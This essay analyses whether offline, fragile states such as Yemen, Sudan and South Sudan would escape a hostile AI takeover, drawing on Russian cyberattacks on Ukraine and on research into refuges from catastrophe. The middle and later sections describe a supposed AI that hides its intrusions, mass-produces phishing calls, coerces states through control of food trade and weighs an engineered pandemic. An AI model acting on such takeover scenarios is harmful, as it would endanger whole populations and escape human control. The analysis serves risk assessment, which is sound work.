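Sensors and backups abroad do not protect equipment in Ukraine from physical attack. On September 23, 2026, Russian drones damaged data centers and other network sites in Kyiv. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that about 100,000 households in the city and surrounding region had trouble with their internet service. Utels, one of at least four providers affected, restored service to most customers within about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network. A third had outages as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region in western Ukraine after what it described as a strike on an internet exchange. CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv* reported that the attack also affected court services.

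On September 25 another Russian strike damaged a Datagroup data center, but the company ran everything from backup sites. The next day Russia hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The Russian defense ministry said the data centers processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said Russian attacks had damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv in September, Первак reported in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*.

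In an interview summarized in InternetUA's *Під землю, за кордон, у хмару* (2026), Deputy Digital Minister Vitalii Balashov said that companies that had duplicated their systems in advance coped with the war much more easily. Others discovered how much they had kept in one place. An information board in one region might run on a server in Kyiv and stop working when a drone hit the building. Balashov said the government was moving its own systems underground, abroad and to the cloud.

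Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads a Ukrainian alliance for digital sovereignty, supports keeping backup copies in other countries but warns that a state that moves all its critical data abroad could lose control of it (Мельник, 2026, *Які ризики має перенесення держсервісів за кордон через атаки РФ на дата-центри*).

Where Russian forces held the network equipment, they could use the network as well as break it. In May 2022, the forces occupying Kherson rerouted the city's internet traffic through Russian networks, which let them censor and monitor the whole city. Bateman observes that holding the equipment allows far more systematic surveillance than remote hacking.

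### War without collapse

Ukraine's record is strong evidence that war alone does not make a state helpless against digital attack, but much weaker evidence about collapsed states, because the Ukrainian state never collapsed. Russia occupied about a fifth of the country, but elsewhere the government kept collecting taxes, paying its staff and giving orders that ministries obeyed. Ukraine also had nearly 300,000 IT workers before the invasion, and rich allies who thought their own security depended on its survival.

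Ukraine also kept digitizing during the war. Diia, a state app for official documents and services, had roughly 14 million users in early 2022 and now has more than 24 million, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. The government used it during the war to take applications from displaced people and reports of damaged homes. Attackers had more to seize in Ukraine each year, but serious incidents became rarer. Low digitization can't explain that decline. Ukraine's defenses may have improved faster than its exposure grew, or Russia may have become less able or less willing to mount big attacks.

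In Yemen, war split the state. When the Houthi movement seized the capital, it also gained control of the country's main internet provider. The internationally recognized government moved to Aden and launched its own provider in 2018. Each side also has its own central bank. A national response team would have to answer to one side, and the other would have little reason to let the team inspect its systems.

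Yemen's network was also much easier to break than Ukraine's. In January 2022, a single air strike by the Saudi-led coalition on a telecommunications building in the port of Hodeidah took nearly the whole country offline for about four days. In Sudan, the RSF caused a near-total blackout by switching off equipment in buildings it held. Russia damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv in one month without causing an outage close to the scale of either.

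Fragile states might not get as much foreign help as Ukraine did. Bateman notes that Western technology companies had strong political, commercial and reputational reasons to support Ukraine, and doubts that they would be as ready to help even Taiwan. A company that protected one side's ministries in Yemen would earn little and might break sanctions, depending on the side.

This evidence doesn't show how much state collapse weakens a country's digital defenses. Measuring that would require comparing two countries at war, one with a working state and one without, that faced equally skilled and persistent hackers, and no such pair exists. Nobody is known to have attacked Sudan's computers the way Russia has attacked Ukraine's. CSIS thought that a cyberattack alone could not force defeat on "any but the most fragile opponent," which leaves open what one might do to a country like Yemen.

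### Would an AI fail where Russia did?

A capable AI would not share the two Russian weaknesses that Bateman rated highest, a shortage of hackers and slowness in replacing malware. It could run as many copies of itself as its computing power allowed, and it could write new versions of its malware in hours. It could also read everything it stole, so it would be less likely than Russia's generals to waste good intelligence.

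An AI could copy some of Russia's newer methods at a much larger scale. Russian hackers now often telephone their targets first, because Ukrainians have learned to distrust unexpected emails. SSSCIP describes callers who speak fluent Ukrainian, use video, and know a good deal about the person or organization. They send the malicious file only after winning the target's trust. A hacking group needs a skilled person for each call, but an AI could make thousands of calls at once.

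By 2025, Ukrainian defenders had found malware that used AI while it was running, and CERT-UA reported that attackers used AI widely and systematically in the first half of 2026. Serious incidents still stayed rare. This is mildly reassuring about AI as a tool people use, but it is weaker evidence about an AI with its own goals, because people still chose the targets and mostly wanted to steal secrets or money.

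Other obstacles Russia faced in Ukraine should also hinder an AI. Russia had missiles, an army and control of a fifth of the country, and its hackers still couldn't make Ukrainians obey. When the mobile operator Kyivstar went down, people bought SIM cards from its competitors, and when the railway's website failed, they queued for paper tickets. People would probably respond the same way to an AI that only disrupted services.

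An AI that hid its actions would be harder to rally against than Russia, because Ukrainians and the governments and companies that helped them knew who their enemy was. Even so, the State Cyber Protection Centre could link only 339 of the 730 incidents it recorded in 2025 to known groups. Many of the other 391 were probably ordinary crime, but an AI's intrusions could be among them without standing out.

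Ukraine's defenses have never kept every attacker out. CERT-UA recorded 988 malware infections in 2025, so the country has protected itself mostly by finding and removing intruders after they got in. If defenders removed 99 percent of those infections within the year, about ten would remain. An AI would only need to keep one of them and wait, whereas Russia would need to use one to change the war, which it has rarely managed so far.

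## Would an offline society stay safe if an AI took power elsewhere?

Ukraine's defenders could count on help from governments and companies abroad. If an AI had already taken power in the United States and Europe, nobody there could help Ukraine or a fragile state with few computers, and the AI could use American and European factories, satellites and money.

The claim that low digitization protects fragile states conflates two questions: whether an AI would take over such a state first, from a foothold inside it, and whether people there would escape a takeover that began in rich countries. South Sudan could be the last country an AI targeted and still end up under its control.

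A formula keeps the two apart:

chance of losing control = h + (1 − h) × w × s

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an AI takes over from inside the country, a 10 percent chance that an AI takes power in the rich world, and a 90 percent chance that it then extends its control to the country. These numbers are invented, but they give a total risk of about 10.8 percent. Eliminating the danger from inside would lower the total only to 9 percent. If the country could somehow cut the chance that a takeover elsewhere reaches it from 90 to 50 percent, the total would fall to 6.9 percent. Under these assumptions, the country's safety depends more on what happens after a takeover elsewhere than on how hard the country is to hack.

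### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's main argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is a reason to think s is high. It doesn't require an AI much smarter than people, because AIs could win by numbers. Karnofsky supposes that a company trains the first human-level system around 2036. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky's figures, adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy. The computing used for training could therefore run the system for

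10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough computing power to run 300 million copies of the AI for a year, a number equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and work out how to run more copies on each computer. Even if many companies and governments had their own AIs, this would not protect people if the AIs cooperated.

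The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing needed to train the system to the computing needed to run it. A system that took a thousandth as much computing to train and the same amount to run would start with 300,000 copies, roughly the staff of a very large company. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs would want to overthrow people and would work together, and leaves the reasons for another essay.

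Karnofsky doesn't discuss regions the AIs have not entered, but his argument gives little reason to think such regions would be safe. The outcome depends on each side's total resources, and fragile states would add almost nothing to the human side. Afghanistan, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen together produce roughly a tenth of one percent of the world's output. Karnofsky also counts people as defeated if AIs have "forcibly contained" them. Villagers in South Sudan could go on herding cattle as before and still be defeated in this sense, because they would have no say in what happened to them next.

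### What would the AI want there?

An AI with no interest in a region might leave it alone. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, suggest that a hostile AI might find it too expensive to hunt down small groups in remote places if they posed no immediate risk to it. They add that its calculation might change over time. The expense would matter less, for example, as the AI grew richer. A $1 billion operation would take 1 percent of the resources of an AI with $100 billion, but 0.001 percent of those of an AI with $100 trillion. An AI could also harm a region it had no interest in, for example if it dammed the upper Nile for electricity and dried out farms in Sudan.

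If the AI wanted land or minerals, some fragile states would be among its first targets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, and Sudan has a lot of sunny, thinly populated land. Having few computers would not protect either country, and a weak army would make it more vulnerable.

The AI might not need to fight for the land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a pasture brings a herding family $300 a year, while an AI would pay $3,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A government that legally owns the pasture could lease it out without asking the family.

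An AI that wanted no rivals would focus most on people who could build another powerful AI or a dangerous weapon. Somalia has no chip factories or AI laboratories, so it would be a low priority. But engineers and soldiers escaping from richer countries might gather in Somalia because the AI was not there, which would give the AI a reason to come. It might also decide that killing everyone, for instance with an engineered pandemic, would take fewer resources than watching them.

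Turchin and Green describe one scenario in which being offline would clearly help. A wrong command or a computer virus causes a large army of drones to attack people indiscriminately. People on a remote island without robots could survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. This depends on the drones not following a plan and nobody resupplying them, so the scenario is little evidence that being offline would protect people from an AI that controls factories. Even in this scenario, Sudan would not be a refuge, because both sides in its war already use drones.

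### Where people might hold out

Researchers who study global catastrophes have looked for the places where people would be most likely to survive one. Turchin and Green's ideal island is several thousand kilometers from any large settlement, away from shipping routes, and home to between 100 and 1,000 people. It has fertile soil, its own sources of energy, a harbor, and a mountain high enough to escape a tsunami. One of their favorites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has no airport, and about 45 people live there at a scientific station, along with 3,000 sheep.

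Turchin and Green also think that peoples of the far north might survive an ice age, but that their chances fall if they depend on rifles and motor boats and forget how to live without them. This is as close as the refuge research comes to saying that a society is safer with less technology. However, Turchin and Green think islands help only in fairly weak catastrophes.

The public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for whole countries that could keep an advanced society going. Their 2020 paper, *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states on their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then by Iceland. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* later combined 14 international indices into a score between 0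 and 1, and the same three countries led, with Australia at 0.71, New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58.

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) first tested whether islands could still feed their people after a nuclear war darkened the sky. The most resilient were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. They also compared islands on 13 factors, including manufacturing, education, political stability and three measures of social cohesion from the Fragile States Index, so a fragile state is bound to do badly on these. Boyd and Wilson even count a high share of internet users as an advantage, because it shows that people can communicate.

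The Solomon Islands, which the World Bank has classed as fragile in recent years, have several of the features that refuge researchers look for. Yemen and South Sudan mostly lack these features.

| Feature | Solomon Islands | Yemen | South Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Remote Pacific islands | On a major shipping route | Borders six countries |
| Food | Grows more than it needs | Imports most of its grain | Relies heavily on food aid |
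| Government | Weak, with serious riots in 2021 | Split between two rival governments | Repeated civil war |
| Industry | Very little | Little | Very little |

The broadest review, *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), draws on 152 documents about catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. It lists low reliance on digital technology as an advantage when infrastructure fails. Farmers who use little fertilizer or pesticide should also be able to maintain their harvests. But good government, wealth and industry helped in every kind of catastrophe, and the documents named Australia as resilient more often than any other country. Jehn and colleagues caution that a small group of researchers wrote many of the relevant papers and concentrated on Australia and New Zealand, so other resilient places may have gone unnoticed.

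The research on how islands would fare after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption does not cover an AI takeover, and its findings may not apply to one. Unlike a volcano, an AI could look for survivors and adjust to what they do. Australia's power plants, mines and ports would help its people through a nuclear winter, but they would also make the country worth seizing. An AI might have less use for the Solomon Islands, which could keep them safe for a while, but the islanders would have little means of stopping it if it did come.

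Even the best refuges depend on trade. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand could probably feed itself in a nuclear winter but might run out of refined fuel and spare parts that it cannot make. In the worst case, it could revert to something like eighteenth-century farming.

### Yemen's imports

Yemen is much more exposed to a loss of trade than New Zealand, although few Yemenis are online. It imports nearly all its fuel, according to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organization. The IMF reported in 2026 that the country's foreign currency reserves barely covered one month of imports, mainly food, energy and medicine. Yemen cannot easily earn more because its oil exports are still blocked, according to the World Bank's *Economic strain deepens in Yemen as regional risks intensify* (2026).

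Aid fills some of the gap. UN Yemen (2026) expected more than 21 million of the country's roughly 40 million people to need assistance this year and estimated that 18.3 million faced acute food insecurity. But donors had covered only 28 percent of the needs in the UN's plan, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Yemen’s Economic Crisis Deepens as Regional Tensions Escalate*.

Supplies in Yemen have already faltered without any AI involved. Fuel imports through its Red Sea ports fell by 73 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to World Food Programme figures in Khabar News Agency's *Yemen Ports See 73% Drop in Fuel Imports* (2026). In October, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Three in four families go hungry in parts of Yemen from new fighting* that a surge in fighting had disrupted supplies to millions of people.

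Most of the companies that sell Yemen its wheat, insure the ships and transfer the payments are abroad, and they depend on computers. An AI that controlled them could starve much of Yemen by canceling a few contracts. It could also offer to continue the shipments in return for obedience, which both of Yemen's rival governments would find hard to refuse. Yemen's lack of computers would not protect it, because the AI would be acting through companies abroad.

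An AI might have no reason to stop the trade, and people who grow their own food would suffer less if it did. A farming village in eastern Congo that buys little besides salt, soap and medicine could survive without trade far longer than Sanaa could. But many such villages rely on foreign aid for vaccines and, in bad years, for food.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever seizes power. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This gives even a dictator some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would lose much of that reason. They would also have less to fear from protests if machines did the policing, because machines wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd,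 as human police might if their neighbors were in it.

The paper's existing example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource and has little need to tax its people. Such a state can keep generals and powerful families loyal by sharing the money with them, while ordinary citizens have little influence over it. South Sudan, which depends on oil exports, fits this description well. Its government provides few services, and aid agencies run many of the clinics.

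AI could make such a government even less dependent on its people. The rulers might lease land and mines to foreign companies run largely by AI, and buy drones with the proceeds. With enough drones, they might need only a few technicians or a maintenance contract instead of thousands of soldiers, who can mutiny when their pay stops. The result would be a dictatorship rather than an AI takeover, as long as the rulers could overrule the machines.

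Low digitization gives some protection against this slower loss of control. A family that lives on its own crops has no wage to lose to AI, and a government without reliable electricity can't easily replace its police with machines. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments into adopting AI anyway, and Kempkey and colleagues suggested that war could do the same.

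The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and answers to them. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil itself damages democracy, since many oil states had bad governments beforehand. Norway's experience offers fragile states little reassurance, because they would enter an AI economy without the institutions that protected Norwegians.

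### Outside the AI economy

A country can also lose control of its future to other people. In the Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that safe, obedient AI would still threaten countries that don't build it. The United States could tax or restrict its AI companies, and American voters have some influence over both decisions. Other countries have to hope for access. Leicht points to the first months of Claude Mythos in 2026, when Washington objected to Anthropic's plan to offer the model more widely, and to a later dispute in which the government used export controls to cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

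Leicht focuses mostly on middle powers such as Japan and European countries, which might try to shut out foreign AI. They could keep getting richer and healthier by today's standards while falling further behind. Leicht compares them to an eighteenth-century country that sat out the Industrial Revolution and kept improving its sailboats until steel-hulled steamships arrived. Leicht discusses poor countries only briefly. They have fewer valuable assets to misuse in this way, but also fewer to bargain with.

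For an offline society, falling behind the outside world in power matters more than losing income. The society could live quietly for decades while that gap grew. Its safety would then depend on the restraint of whoever controlled the most advanced AI, or of the AI itself.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, already live offline. They have no computers and try to kill anyone who lands. Turchin and Green include the island among their possible refuges and think its people might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared. But the islanders are safe because India, a much stronger state, has decided to leave them alone, not because they have spears and arrows. India bans anyone from approaching within five nautical miles and did not punish the islanders when they killed an American missionary in 2018, though it could change this policy.

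### How long will people stay offline?

Any protection from low digitization has to last until a dangerous AI appears. Karnofsky's example assumes human-level AI arrives around 2036, ten years from now. A country that is offline today could have nearly half its people online by then if it connected as fast as Myanmar did in the 2010s.

Many poor countries are trying to digitize as fast as they can. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) reports that Kenya hopes to gain a million jobs in five years from work such as running call centers for foreign companies. Fifteen African countries had published AI strategies by 2025, and an alliance of African countries had set up a $60 billion fund for AI. The article warns that AI may soon do much of this outsourced work more cheaply. That could weaken one reason for getting connected, but the article predicts that poor countries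 will still need better digital infrastructure to find other ways to earn a living.

Donors are also pushing fragile states to digitize. The World Bank has helped pay for the digital identity system that Somalia's government launched in 2023. Donors like such systems because they make fraud harder. A ministry that refused to computerize its payroll might find it harder to get donor money for salaries.

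Satellite internet removes another obstacle, the cost of laying cables through a war zone. Starlink became officially available in Yemen in 2024, although the Houthis opposed it. In Kenya, SpaceX has offered a limited plan for about $10 a month. Most families in South Sudan couldn't afford that, but a village could share one dish, and an AI would need only one terminal in a market town to talk to people there. In some countries, satellites already connect directly to ordinary phones.

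War and poverty could still slow digitization. Satellite dishes need electricity, donors have been cutting their budgets, and people who can't read or afford a phone will stay offline for longer. Some places will also keep their paper records after they connect.

Governments would struggle to keep their people offline. Even the Taliban's leader kept Afghanistan offline for only two days. Few governments would give up mobile payments or medical advice by phone to guard against an AI takeover that may never happen, and the people who went without these services would be some of the poorest in the world.
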